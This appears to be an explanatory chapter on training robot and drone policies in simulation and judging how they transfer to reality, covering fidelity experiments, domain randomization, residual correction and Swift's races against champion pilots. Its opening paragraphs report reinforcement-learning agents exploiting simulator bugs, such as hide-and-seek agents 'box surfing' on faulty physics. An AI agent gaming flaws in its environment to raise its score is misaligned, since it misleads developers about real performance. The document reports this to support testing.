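Karl Sims, who used simulated evolution to design creatures that could swim and walk, warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that if a bug or even a rounding error let energy leak into the simulated world, the creatures would inevitably find and exploit it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, describes similar behaviour in teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders built shelters out of boxes and walls, and the seekers learned to reach them by riding a box across the floor. They could do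 this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. In other runs, the hiders exploited a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the playing area so that the seekers couldn't use them.

These exploits are obvious on video, but a policy that gains a few points from slightly wrong friction looks normal. One check is to rerun the trained policy with a shorter time step, which reduces the errors from dividing continuous motion into steps. If the score falls sharply, the policy probably depended on those errors. The check won't reveal a wrong friction value, which stays the same at any time step.

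Choosing among policies also makes scores too optimistic, even if none of the policies exploits anything. Suppose a team has 100 equally good policies and scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing a policy on 100 flights gives an error of this size if its true success rate is 50 percent. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top policy will therefore look about

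2.5 × 5 = 12.5 points

better than it is. With ten policies the excess would be about 7.7 points, and with 1,000 about 16.

In practice, some policies are better than others, so part of the top policy's lead is real. If true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The top policy will then score nearly 18 points above average, and about half of that lead will be real.

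A developer should pick the winning policy on one set of simulated flights and report its score on another, which removes the part of the excess that comes from chance. The part that comes from the simulator's errors remains. For example, a simulator that underestimates air resistance at high speed will overrate the fastest policies every time. An assessor should therefore ask how many training runs, reward settings and saved versions the developers compared before choosing the policy they reported.

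### What fidelity experiments have found

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, challenged the idea that more realistic physics gives better transfer. They trained policies to guide four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings to a given point, using a depth camera. One training method simulated the legs and their contact with the floor 240 times a second. The other ignored the legs and, once a second, moved the robot to where its commanded speed would take it. The team tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each combination of training method and simulator.

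The policies trained with simple motion reached the goal in every run. Those trained with full physics reached it in 40 percent of runs if they were trained in the Habitat simulator and 67 percent if they were trained in another simulator, iGibson. The full-physics policies also came too close to obstacles far more often. Those from Habitat did so about 41 times per run, compared with three for the Habitat policies trained with simple motion.

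Truong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that simple motion is much faster to compute. In one comparison, a policy trained with simple motion completed 500 million steps in less than half the time a policy trained with full physics took to complete 50 million. The second is that the policies trained with full physics adapted too closely to their own simulator. One succeeded 49.8 percent of the time in Habitat but only 22.3 percent in iGibson, although both use the same physics engine.

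Another reason not to read the result as evidence against accuracy is that the detailed simulator modelled a walking controller the real robot didn't use. Spot runs its manufacturer's own controller, which the researchers couldn't reproduce, so much of the simulator's extra detail was wrong. A small amount of measured detail did help. The team recorded 6,000 differences between the speeds they commanded and the speeds Spot reached, and added similar errors to the simple simulator. Success stayed at 100 percent, and a score for taking short routes rose from about 83 to 88.8 out of 100.

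The paper limits its conclusion to tasks that a policy can control through high-level commands, and excludes skilled hand movements and the control of walking itself. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) lists other cases where simplified simulators helped, including in autonomous driving, but also identifies a drawback. A simulator that doesn't model a robot's legs cannot represent where its feet are, so two situations that look identical in simulation may lead to different results in reality. A correction learned from real data therefore has to account for what the robot did over the last few steps, because its current state in the simulator doesn't contain enough information.

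For robots that handle objects, the evidence on how realistic a simulator's images and physics must be is mixed. Jin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 real-world trials of policies trained with different simulator settings. More realistic images improved real-world success on all five tasks, but most of the gain came from moving to a medium level of realism. Realistic physics helped less, even though the comparison simulator had extreme values for gravity, friction and bounciness.

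Zhang and colleagues used a simulator to test policies rather than train them, and their results were more varied. They removed either the colour matching or the fitted physics and measured how closely simulated success rates still followed real ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Task | Full simulator | Without colour matching | Without fitted physics |
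|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.905 |
| Threading a rope | 0.901 | 0.714 | 0.832 |
| Packing a soft toy | 0.944 | 0.805 | 0.694 |

Colour mattered most for the rigid block, probably because the robot had to judge the block's position from images. Physics mattered most for the toy, whose limbs had to bend to fit into a box. Each success rate came from only 16 to 27 trials, so small differences in the table mean little, but the drops to 0.529 and 0.694 are large. They suggest that whether physics or appearance matters more depends on the task.

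Both studies treat visual realism as a property of single images. Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity* that judging images one at a time can miss what the policy needs. Their robot moves an ultrasound probe over an artificial body until it reaches a target view. A policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 390 of 400 real attempts. The researchers then distorted how the simulated anatomy changed as the probe moved, while keeping each image about as realistic as before, and trained a new policy at each level of distortion.

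| Average distortion (mm) | Success in simulator (of 100) | Success in reality (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 97 |
| 4.5 | 99 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 73 |
| 5.5 | 100 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 100 | 0 |

The problem did not show up in the simulated scores or in a standard measure of image realism, which barely changed. The policies had learned the distorted relationship between movement and image very well, but that relationship did not hold for a real probe.

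Feedback explains why the collapse was sudden. Suppose each correction leaves a fraction ρ of the probe's distance from its target, and other errors add at most β millimetres each time. The distance then settles at no more than β/(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.8 and β = 1, this limit is 5 millimetres. Qian and colleagues show that a mismatch that grows with the probe's movement can increase ρ itself. At ρ = 0.9 the limit doubles to 10 millimetres, and at ρ = 1 there is no limit, so the probe may drift away. A policy can therefore tolerate a growing simulator error for some time and then fail almost completely. The experiment used one type of robot and no patients, so its threshold of about 5 millimetres cannot be assumed to hold elsewhere.

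A simulator can also deliberately leave out a lot of detail. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) matched the layout of the task and tuned the arm until its simulated path stayed within about 2 centimetres of the real one, but did not try to match textures, lighting or backgrounds. Because the training also used real demonstrations, the results don't show that such a simulator would be enough by itself.

Research on human pilots has also questioned the value of realism. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) combined the results of 26 experiments and found that jet trainees who used both a simulator and an aircraft consistently did better than those who used only an aircraft. *Training Effectiveness of Whole Body Flight Simulator Motion* (De Winter, Dodou and Mulder, 2012) found an average benefit from moving the cockpit, but it varied with the task and the trainees'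 experience, and many of the experiments tested transfer to another simulator rather than to an aircraft. *It Is Not How Much You Have but How You Use It* (Salas, Bowers and Rhodenizer, 1998) argued that training design matters more than the realism of the equipment. These findings apply only loosely to learned policies, since a person knows that a simulator is artificial and can ignore a false cue.

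### Deciding which aspects must be faithful

How accurate a simulator must be depends on the claim and its margin. If drone A beats drone B by 15 points in a simulator, an inaccuracy matters to the claim that A is better only if it could change that lead by about 15 points. The same inaccuracy might invalidate a claim that A will pass 90 percent of real gates.

| Claim | What must be faithful | What can be wrong |
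|---|---|---|
| A numerical success rate | Anything that noticeably changes the rate, including starting conditions and the definition of success | Details that the policy corrects for or never encounters |
| A ranking of policies | Aspects that affect some policies more than others, such as images if only one of them uses a camera | Errors that cost every policy about the same |
| Superiority to humans | What each side can sense, how it controls the machine, and which risks and physical costs it faces | Errors that affect humans and the agent equally |
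| Safety | Rare faults, extreme conditions, other people's behaviour and protective systems | The average score |

To find out which aspects of the simulation affect the margin, developers can rerun the finished policy and change one aspect at a time by as much as it might plausibly differ in reality. For a drone, that might mean adding 20 milliseconds of delay, weakening the battery or simulating a gust at the gate. If the claim still holds comfortably, the simulator is probably accurate enough in that respect. The changes should go somewhat beyond the expected range because performance can drop suddenly, as when Qian and colleagues' robot went from near-perfect success to near-total failure within one millimetre of distortion. Developers should also try some changes together, since a drone that can cope with either a delay or a weak battery may not cope with both.

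Such tests can't reveal an effect that nobody thought to include, so developers must also compare the simulator with the real machine. *Physical AI* recommends sending the same sequence of commands to both and comparing the movements. This isolates errors in motion, but it doesn't test how the policy reacts to what it senses. For that, developers can move the real and simulated sensors along the same path and compare how the readings change. They should also check whether some of the simulated successes would count as successes in reality.

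Another way to check a simulator is to compare what causes failures in it with what causes them in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three simulators with real tests of five robot policies. In the real tests, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changes in layout and then changes in appearance. Only one simulator, REALM, reproduced that order, and it also ranked the policies most accurately overall. Three simulators are too few to establish a general rule, but the check takes little effort. If a real drone fails mostly in gusts and the simulated one fails mostly in poor light, similar success rates are probably a coincidence, and the simulator is a poor guide to how the drone will perform on a windier course.

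## Training across randomized simulators

Some properties of a machine and its surroundings are hard to measure, and others change during operation as batteries drain, joints wear or lighting changes. Domain randomization is a training method for such cases. If developers don't know a drone's exact delay or air drag, they train its policy in many versions of the simulator with different values for each, hoping that the real drone will resemble at least one of them.

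### The procedure

1. The developers choose which parameters to vary, such as mass, friction, delay, lighting or surface texture.
2. They choose a range for each, for example a control delay of 10 to 40 milliseconds.
3. At the start of every episode (one attempt at the task), the training program draws a value for each parameter and runs the attempt with those values.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over all the draws.

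Write ξ for one set of drawn values, M(ξ) for the simulator with those values, and p for the distribution they come from. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ J(π, M(ξ)) ], with ξ drawn from p,

where J is expected performance, as before. Ordinary training is the special case in which p puts all its weight on one setting, the nominal simulator.

A made-up example shows the benefits and drawbacks of this objective. The table gives the success rates of three drone policies flying through a gate at different control delays. The nominal simulator has a delay of 20 milliseconds.

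| Delay (ms) | Fast policy | Steady policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | 96% | 90% | 75% |
| 30 | 70% | 88% | 75% |
| 40 | 25% | 84% | 75% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 60 | 0% | 10% | 75% |

Training in the nominal simulator alone favours the fast policy. Training on delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds favours the steady policy, which averages 88 percent against 72 for the fast policy and 75 for the slow one. The steady policy scores 6 points lower than the fast one at the nominal delay, but 59 points higher if the real delay is 40 milliseconds. Extending the range to 60 milliseconds favours the slow policy, which averages 75 percent against 69 for the steady one. If the real delay is only 20 milliseconds, the slow policy scores 15 points lower than the steady one.

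Because the objective is an average, training can favour a policy that does badly in part of the range. A policy that passed 100, 100, 100 and 60 percent of gates at the first four delays would average 90 percent and beat the steady policy, despite being much worse at 40 milliseconds. A policy with a high average over randomized simulators may therefore still do badly in some of them.

### Varying what the camera sees

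Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. They suspected that with enough variety in training, the real world would be just another variation to the network. Every simulated image had a new camera position, new lights, up to ten irrelevant objects and new textures on everything, including the robot. The textures were flat colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. Because the target's colour also changed, the network could recognise it only by shape and size.

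In 480 real images, the networks located eight geometric objects with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres. The team passed position estimates from two of the most consistently accurate networks to standard motion-planning software, and a robot picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter. The robot hadn't learned the grasping movement, so the experiment is evidence that simulated training can transfer for perception, but it didn't test transfer for control.

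Tobin and colleagues removed the variations one at a time to find out which mattered. The table gives the average error, in centimetres, on real images.

| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

A network trained without distractors located an object accurately when it was alone but was off by 7 centimetres when distractors were present. The other variation in its training did not make up for their absence. Accuracy also fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000.

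*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) reports a similar benefit for locating a cube. Random textures cut the error on real images from 7.55 to 2.52 centimetres, and varying the objects' colours brought it down to 1.62. When the look of the real scene changed, the network trained in simulation was off by 1.39 centimetres, compared with 3.08 for a network trained on a small set of real images. Training the simulation-trained network a little further on real images, known as fine-tuning, reduced the error to 0.14. Randomization can therefore beat a small real data set, but combining them did far better than either alone, so a developer who relies on zero-shot transfer may get much less accuracy than fine-tuning would provide.

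A drone also has to control its flight while it processes camera images. In *Deep Drone Racing*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to choose a direction and speed from the camera image, and a conventional controller to turn these into motor commands. They trained only the network in simulation, with 30 textures for the walls and floor, ten for the gates, several gate shapes and random lighting.

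They then flew the drone around a real track and compared the network trained in simulation with one trained on images of that track, which they had collected by carrying the drone around by hand. The two networks did about equally well with four or two lamps on, as in those images. With only one lamp on, the network trained in simulation did better. It had seen a wider range of lighting than the researchers had set up in the room, which is an advantage of simulated data. The drone flew at only 2 metres per second, though, so these flights provide little evidence about the physics of fast flight.

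Loquercio and colleagues also compared the factors, using the network's prediction errors on about 10,000 real images. Varying the lighting mattered most and varying the gate's shape mattered least, probably because the real gates already looked like the simulated ones. They left the background out of this comparison because earlier work had shown it to be essential. In their own simulated flights against unfamiliar backgrounds, a drone trained without background variation couldn't pass a single gate. The order of importance probably won't carry over to other tasks, because it depends on where the simulator differs most from the real track. Errors on still images also predict crashes only imperfectly.

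### Varying the physics: OpenAI's robot hand

A robot hand that turns an object in its palm depends on friction and contact forces, which are hard to measure and which simulators model inaccurately. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI used randomized simulators to train a policy for a five-fingered hand to rotate a block to one requested orientation after another. The score was the number of successes in a row, up to 50. On the real hand, a policy trained without randomization had a median score of zero. Randomization raised the median to 13, still far below the median of 50 in the simulator.

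Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) later used the same hand to manipulate a harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Ordinary software worked out the solution, and the hand carried it out by turning the top face 90 degrees and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The experiment therefore tested dexterity, and it is a mistake to cite it as an example of a machine that learned to solve the puzzle.

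The team first improved the simulator. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and saw that the fingers moved differently, so they added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger except the thumb and fitted the remaining parameters to the recordings. This process, called system identification, improved performance significantly. They matched the cube only roughly, as a starting point for randomization.

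The researchers then varied friction, gravity, object sizes, delays and slack in the joints. They simulated sensor noise that changed at every step, as well as noise that stayed fixed for a whole episode to imitate persistent errors. They also used random neural networks to generate disturbances that stood in for unmodelled physical effects.

With the block, choosing the ranges had taken a lot of manual tuning and repeated tests on the robot. For the cube, Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

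1. Each physical parameter starts at its calibrated value, with a range of zero width.
2. The program picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, and draws all the others at random from theirs.
3. It runs the policy and stores the score for that end of the range.
4. When it has enough scores, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inwards.

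Suppose the friction range runs from 0.9 to 1.1 times the calibrated value. If the hand handles the cube well at 1.1, the upper limit might rise to 1.12, but if it keeps dropping the cube there, the limit comes back down. The training therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. The cube policy needed several months of training and about 13,000 years of simulated experience, run on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

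In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy solved a full scramble, which needed 26 face turns, 20 percent of the time, and completed 15 face turns, enough for an easier scramble, 60 percent of the time. With only ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the full-scramble success rate runs from about 3 to 56 percent. The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system also had to estimate these angles from camera images, the hand solved no full scrambles and completed 15 face turns in 20 percent of trials.

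The full sequence had 43 turns and flips. The best policy completed about 27 of them on average, while a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges completed fewer than two. However, the best policy had also trained for much longer, and a shorter run with automatic ranges averaged only about four. Some of the gain must come from the extra training, although wider ranges presumably made the extra training worthwhile.

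Heavy randomization no longer requires a large laboratory's computers, at least for walking. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while varying the robot's dynamics and the terrain and pushing the robot at random. They then ran the policies on two types of real humanoid robot. Walking is a different problem from handling a cube, so the two training times aren't directly comparable.

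### Why it can work without real data

Chen and colleagues worked out when a policy trained only in simulation can do well in the real world. They model a randomized simulator as a set of M possible worlds that share the same states, actions and rewards but differ in the probabilities of what happens next. One of these worlds is the real one, but the developers don't know which. Training finds the policy with the best average performance over all M worlds, weighted equally. They ask how far this policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real world.

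The answer depends heavily on whether the policy has memory. A drone policy that reacts only to the latest observation has to behave the same way whatever the delay, so its average over the six delays in the example can't exceed the slow policy's 75 percent. A policy with memory can compare its recent commands with the drone's responses, work out the delay, and fly accordingly. If it could do this instantly and without hurting its performance, it would match the best entry in every row of the table and average 86 percent.

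OpenAI's experiments support this. In the 2018 block task, policies with memory achieved a median of 13 successes in a row on the real robot hand, compared with 3.5 for policies without memory. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that the later policy adapted during a trial. They suggest that the range of simulated worlds had become too wide for the network to memorise a separate solution for each, so it learned a general way of adjusting.

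Chen and colleagues' proof rests on a simple comparison:

1. Imagine a policy designed by hand that first tries some informative actions, rules out worlds that don't fit the results, and then acts as well as possible for the world that remains. Suppose its shortfall is at most C in every world.
2. The trained policy has the best average performance of any policy, so its average shortfall is also at most C.
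3. A shortfall can't be negative. The trained policy's shortfalls over all M worlds add up to at most M·C, so its shortfall in the real world alone is at most M·C.

The size of C depends on how easy the worlds are to tell apart. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in at least one situation, the total shortfall grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H, the number of steps in the task. If some worlds are nearly identical, it may grow with √H, apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, a task 100 times as long has about ten times the total shortfall and about a tenth of the shortfall per step. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee slower growth than √H in general.

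These guarantees have conditions, some of them demanding. The real environment must be among the possible simulated ones. If the parameters vary continuously, the draws must have a reasonable chance of landing near the real values, and the policy's performance must change smoothly around them. The proof also assumes that training finds the policy with the best average performance, which practical reinforcement learning may not do.

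Another condition rules out permanent failure by requiring that, in every possible world, the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the shortfall can be about as large as the total reward available. For example, a drone that swerves to test its own delay may hit the gate and be wrecked before it can use what it learned. The theory therefore gives some support for using randomization on tasks where mistakes can be undone, but it doesn't support a safety claim.

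### Fitting the ranges to recorded data

The factor M in the last step of the proof comes from drawing all the worlds equally often, which gives reality a weight of only 1/M. Developers often have some recordings from the real machine, and uniform randomization ignores them. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that uses the recordings to choose the distribution before training starts. Among normal distributions over the parameters, it selects the one that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. That is the p that maximises the sum, over all recorded transitions, of

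log E[ P(next state | state, action, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p.

If the fitted distribution gives the real world a probability of at least α, the argument above limits the shortfall to C/α. With 100 possible worlds, the limit is 100·C for uniform draws and 2·C for a fitted distribution that gives the real world a probability of one half. The next table compares how the bounds grow with the number of worlds and steps.

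| Possible worlds | Uniform draws | Fitted draws |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly distinguishable | M³ log(MH) | M² log(MH) |
| Possibly near-identical | √(M³H log(MH)) | √(MH log(MH)) |

In both rows the improvement is a factor of M. The bounds describe the worst case and leave out constants, so they don't imply that a real drone would do 100 times better with 100 possible worlds. But they show that even imprecise knowledge of the real machine can help a lot, because raising the weight on reality from 1 percent to 50 percent helps far more than raising it from 50 percent to 100 percent.

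Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution approaches the true parameters as recordings accumulate, provided that no other distribution would reproduce the same behaviour. That condition could easily fail in practice. If a drone has only ever hovered, many different values of high-speed drag fit its recordings equally well, and more hours of hovering won't narrow them down.

With limited data, the fitted distribution can also become very narrow around a wrong value, which would bring back the brittleness that randomization was meant to prevent. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add a bonus for keeping the distribution wide, which they tested on a lifting task with four unknown masses. The bonus reduced the distance between the estimated and true masses from 6.19 to 1.44 kilograms with 20 recordings, and from 3.35 to 2.28 with 40. The version with the bonus did worse with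 40 recordings than with 20, so chance clearly affects these figures. The experiment is weak evidence about transfer to an actual robot, because the "real" system was also a simulator and the comparison covered estimates of mass rather than policies.

### Where randomization falls short

Randomization can't protect a policy against a factor that nobody thought to vary. Fickinger and colleagues bound the shortfall when reality lies outside the set of simulators. Their bound includes an extra term of 4H²Δ, where H is the number of steps in the task and Δ is the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state. For a task of 100 steps with at most 1 point of reward each, a Δ of 0.001 adds 40 points to the bound, out of a possible 100. As in the simulation lemma, this term grows with the square of the task's length.

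In a recent example, a bell-pressing robot built by Jin and colleagues nearly always failed until the researchers varied the height of the simulated table. Someone setting up the simulator might well have worried about lighting and overlooked table height. Even with table height varied, the robot failed in most trials, so randomization alone had not solved a fairly simple manipulation task in 2026.

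An omitted factor can also be more abstract than a physical quantity. Loquercio and colleagues varied the look of their simulated tracks but kept the layout roughly the same. They explain that a network trained this way picks up habits that suit the layout, such as always turning right when no gate is in view, and they expect it to fail on a figure-eight track.

Choosing the ranges still takes judgement. A range that is too narrow excludes the real value, and one that is too wide produces something like the slow drone policy. Automatic widening removes the manual work, but it stops expanding each range where the policy starts to fail, regardless of the real value. It may stop too early for a difficult parameter, or continue far beyond plausible values for an easy one. Starting from calibrated values, as Akkaya and colleagues did, reduces the risk of stopping too early but doesn't remove it.

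Their method also draws each parameter independently of the others, as simple randomization usually does, but real faults tend to occur together. A cold battery may both weaken a drone's motors and slow their response. If the real machine is in the worst tenth of the range for five parameters at once, independent draws will produce a comparable simulator only about once in 100,000 episodes. Such episodes hardly affect the average, so training does little to prepare the policy for them.

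Real-world performance also has to be measured, even when an agent succeeds across many simulators. Several of the experiments recorded results both in simulation and in the real world. *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (2022) summarises an earlier study of robot navigation in mazes that did the same. The developers in that study had varied the height of the walls, the textures and the lighting.

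| Task | In the simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Locating objects (Tobin and colleagues) | Error of 0.3–0.5 cm | Error of about 1.5 cm |
| Turning a block (OpenAI) | Median of 50 in a row | Median of 13 in a row |
| Navigating a maze | 72% success | 46% success |

All three systems worked in reality but did much worse there than in the simulator. The gap for the block may be larger than it looks, since OpenAI stopped counting at 50.

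The simulated average describes performance over a population of imaginary machines that the developers choose, so choosing better ranges wouldn't turn it into a forecast. In the drone example, the steady policy scores 88 percent if they include delays of up to 40 milliseconds and 69 percent if they include delays of up to 60, although neither the policy nor the real drone has changed.

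## Correcting a simulator with real data: drone racing against human champions

Randomization prepares a policy for many possible machines because the developers don't know which one it will control. If they have the machine, they can measure it and correct the simulator instead. In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a course of gates at up to about 100 km/h while watching live video from an onboard camera. The sport is the clearest public case of policies trained in simulation beating human champions on real machines. One such policy, Swift, won races against three champions in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*.

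### How Swift's developers corrected their simulator

Kaufmann and colleagues began with system identification. They chose equations for the forces on the drone and fitted the unknown numbers in them to measurements. A simplified example is the drag along one axis,

F = −(a·v + b·v·|v|),

where v is the speed and a and b are unknown. Motion capture, a set of cameras around the hall that track the drone very accurately, shows how the real drone accelerates and therefore what force acts on it. The developers then pick the a and b that best match the recordings. Swift's equations had further terms, such as motor speed.

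The team also fitted a model of the battery and reproduced the quirks of the flight controller, the onboard program that turns thrust and rotation commands into motor commands. The simulator could then predict individual motor commands with less than 1 percent error.

Fitted equations still leave errors, because real air doesn't follow a short formula and real sensors make mistakes. A residual model predicts these remaining errors from real data. Swift's developers built one for motion and one for perception:

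1. They trained a first policy in the fitted simulator for 100 million steps.
2. They flew it on the real track for three full races, about 50 seconds in total. Motion capture told the policy where it was, while the drone also recorded what its own sensors reported.
3. They calculated the perception error at each moment, which is the drone's own estimate of its position, velocity and orientation minus the motion-capture values. They also calculated the motion error, which is the real acceleration minus the simulated one.
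4. They fitted a model to each kind of error and added both models to the simulator.
5. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.
6. They raced the new policy using only the drone's own sensors.

The motion errors were largely repeatable, so a simple model was enough to correct them. For each simulated moment, the program finds the five recorded moments with the most similar state and thrust command, and adds their average error to the simulated acceleration. Suppose the simulator predicts an acceleration of 20 m/s² in a hard turn, and the five closest recordings have errors of −1.3, −1.1, −1.0, −0.9 and −0.7. The average is −1.0, so the corrected simulator uses 19 m/s².

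Perception errors were partly random. Images blur at high speed, and the drone's position estimate drifts by a different amount on each flight. The team therefore used Gaussian processes, statistical models that can generate many smooth curves consistent with the recorded errors. The errors on each simulated flight followed such curves, so they built up and persisted as real ones do.

Fifty seconds of data was probably enough because the fitted equations already explained most of the motion and the recordings came from the track where Swift would race. But a retrained policy flies slightly differently, so it may meet errors that the first flights didn't record. To check, the team flew the retrained policy, fitted new residual models and trained again. The lap time in simulation changed by about 0.02 seconds, compared with the 0.16 seconds that separated Swift's laps from the humans'.

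In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated tests, either realistic sensing errors or more accurate aerodynamics kept the method with a precomputed path from finishing. Learned policies trained without real data also failed, with or without randomization in training. The comparison favoured Swift because the sensing errors came from the residual model used in its training. The other methods completed more of the track when given the same model, but only Swift finished reliably.

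### Fifteen wins in 25 races

Each lap was 75 metres long with seven gates, and the first drone to finish three laps won. The pilots had a week to practise on the track. Their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's.

| Opponent | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
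| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss national champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races against the three pilots. If they count as one opponent, the method used for the dogfights gives a one-sided 95 percent lower bound of about 0.42 on Swift's chance of winning a race. Because that bound is below 0.5, the races show that Swift could compete with champions, but not that it was more likely than not to beat them.

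Swift's times are better evidence that it was faster. Its best race was half a second quicker than the best human one, and over hundreds of laps its times had a lower average and a smaller spread. The averages somewhat overstate its advantage, because the humans chose on each lap whether to push for speed, while Swift always did. Of its ten losses, four were due to colliding with a gate, four to colliding with the opponent, and only two to being slower.

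Swift took off 120 milliseconds earlier than the humans on average, and it also gained time in tight turns. The humans were faster on some other parts of the track and could race tactically, for example by slowing down to protect a clear lead. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

Kaufmann and colleagues list the advantages on each side. Swift had an inertial sensor that measured its acceleration and rotation, which the pilots, sitting on the ground, could not feel. Swift also reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. The pilots' camera refreshed 120 times a second, four times as often as Swift's. Some of Swift's lead may therefore come from faster reactions rather than better flying, and no one has tested this by racing Swift with an artificial delay.

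"Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning" says that a change in lighting could cause Swift to fail, because its perception system assumes that the track looks as it did in training. Human pilots cope with such changes. They can also hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, whereas Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. Swift's preparation depended on motion capture at the race track, which an outside competition may not allow.

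### What motion capture does to a claim of superiority

The same laboratory raced another policy against the same three champions in June 2022. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) mainly tests whether reinforcement learning controls a drone better than optimal control, in which a program uses equations of the drone's motion to calculate the best commands. The researchers tested two forms of optimal control. Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest possible flight in advance and tries to get the drone to each point on schedule. Contouring control also follows a path but adjusts the timing during the flight.

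The team prepared all three methods with a simple simulator, then tested them in that simulator, in a more realistic one and on a real drone. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

| Method | Simple simulator | Realistic simulator | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 4.92 s, 44% | No lap, 0% | No lap, 0% |
| Contouring control | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.54 s, 50% |
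| Reinforcement learning | 5.14 s, 100% | 5.26 s, 100% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Lap times in the simple simulator ranked the methods in the wrong order. Trajectory tracking was the fastest there but crashed the real drone immediately after launch. Success rates ranked the methods correctly, probably because those tests varied the starting position, thrust and drag, which penalised methods with no margin for error. The realistic simulator was not uniformly closer to reality, since it underestimated contouring control and overestimated reinforcement learning.

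Song and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning won because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better goal. When they trained a policy to follow the precomputed trajectory, it did so less accurately than optimal control, and both failed in the realistic simulator. When they rewarded progress towards the next gate instead, the policy passed every gate in that simulator, even without randomization. Rewarding progress lets a drone that has drifted take a new line from wherever it is, instead of wasting effort or crashing as it tries to return to a planned path.

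This result is hard to reconcile with Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, in which a similar policy without real data could not complete a lap when only the aerodynamics changed. It is unclear why the results differ, but the need for real data may depend on details of the policy's training as well as on the simulator.

Song and colleagues' policy competed against the human pilots in time trials rather than head-to-head races. The pilots again had a week of practice, on a track that Schaepper had designed, and could fly either an identical drone or their own with similar capabilities. After ten minutes of training in simulation, the policy set the best lap times, and its times varied less than the pilots' did. But motion capture gave it near-perfect information about its position throughout, and it reacted faster than the humans.

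The time trials therefore support only the claim that a policy which knows exactly where it is can fly this track faster than champions who have to work out their position from video. They don't show that the drone would win without motion capture. They also don't cleanly isolate flying skill, because the policy passed closer to the gates than the pilots dared, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to its accurate position data. Kaufmann and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote this study, say that relying on motion capture makes a comparison with human pilots unfair.

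### Racing with onboard sensors only

The 2025 drone championship of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) banned motion capture, even in preparation. The organisers supplied the drones and designed the track, which the teams couldn't measure precisely. Each drone had one camera and an inertial sensor. A team from Delft University of Technology won, and *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes its system. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) calls this the first time an autonomous drone beat human champions in an international competition.

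MonoRace uses one neural network to mark the pixels that belong to gates, and ordinary software then calculates the drone's position from the corners of the gates and a map of the track. A second, very small network turns that position and the drone's motion into motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained the second network in a simplified simulator, varying most physical parameters by 40 to 50 percent, and used it on the real drone without further training.

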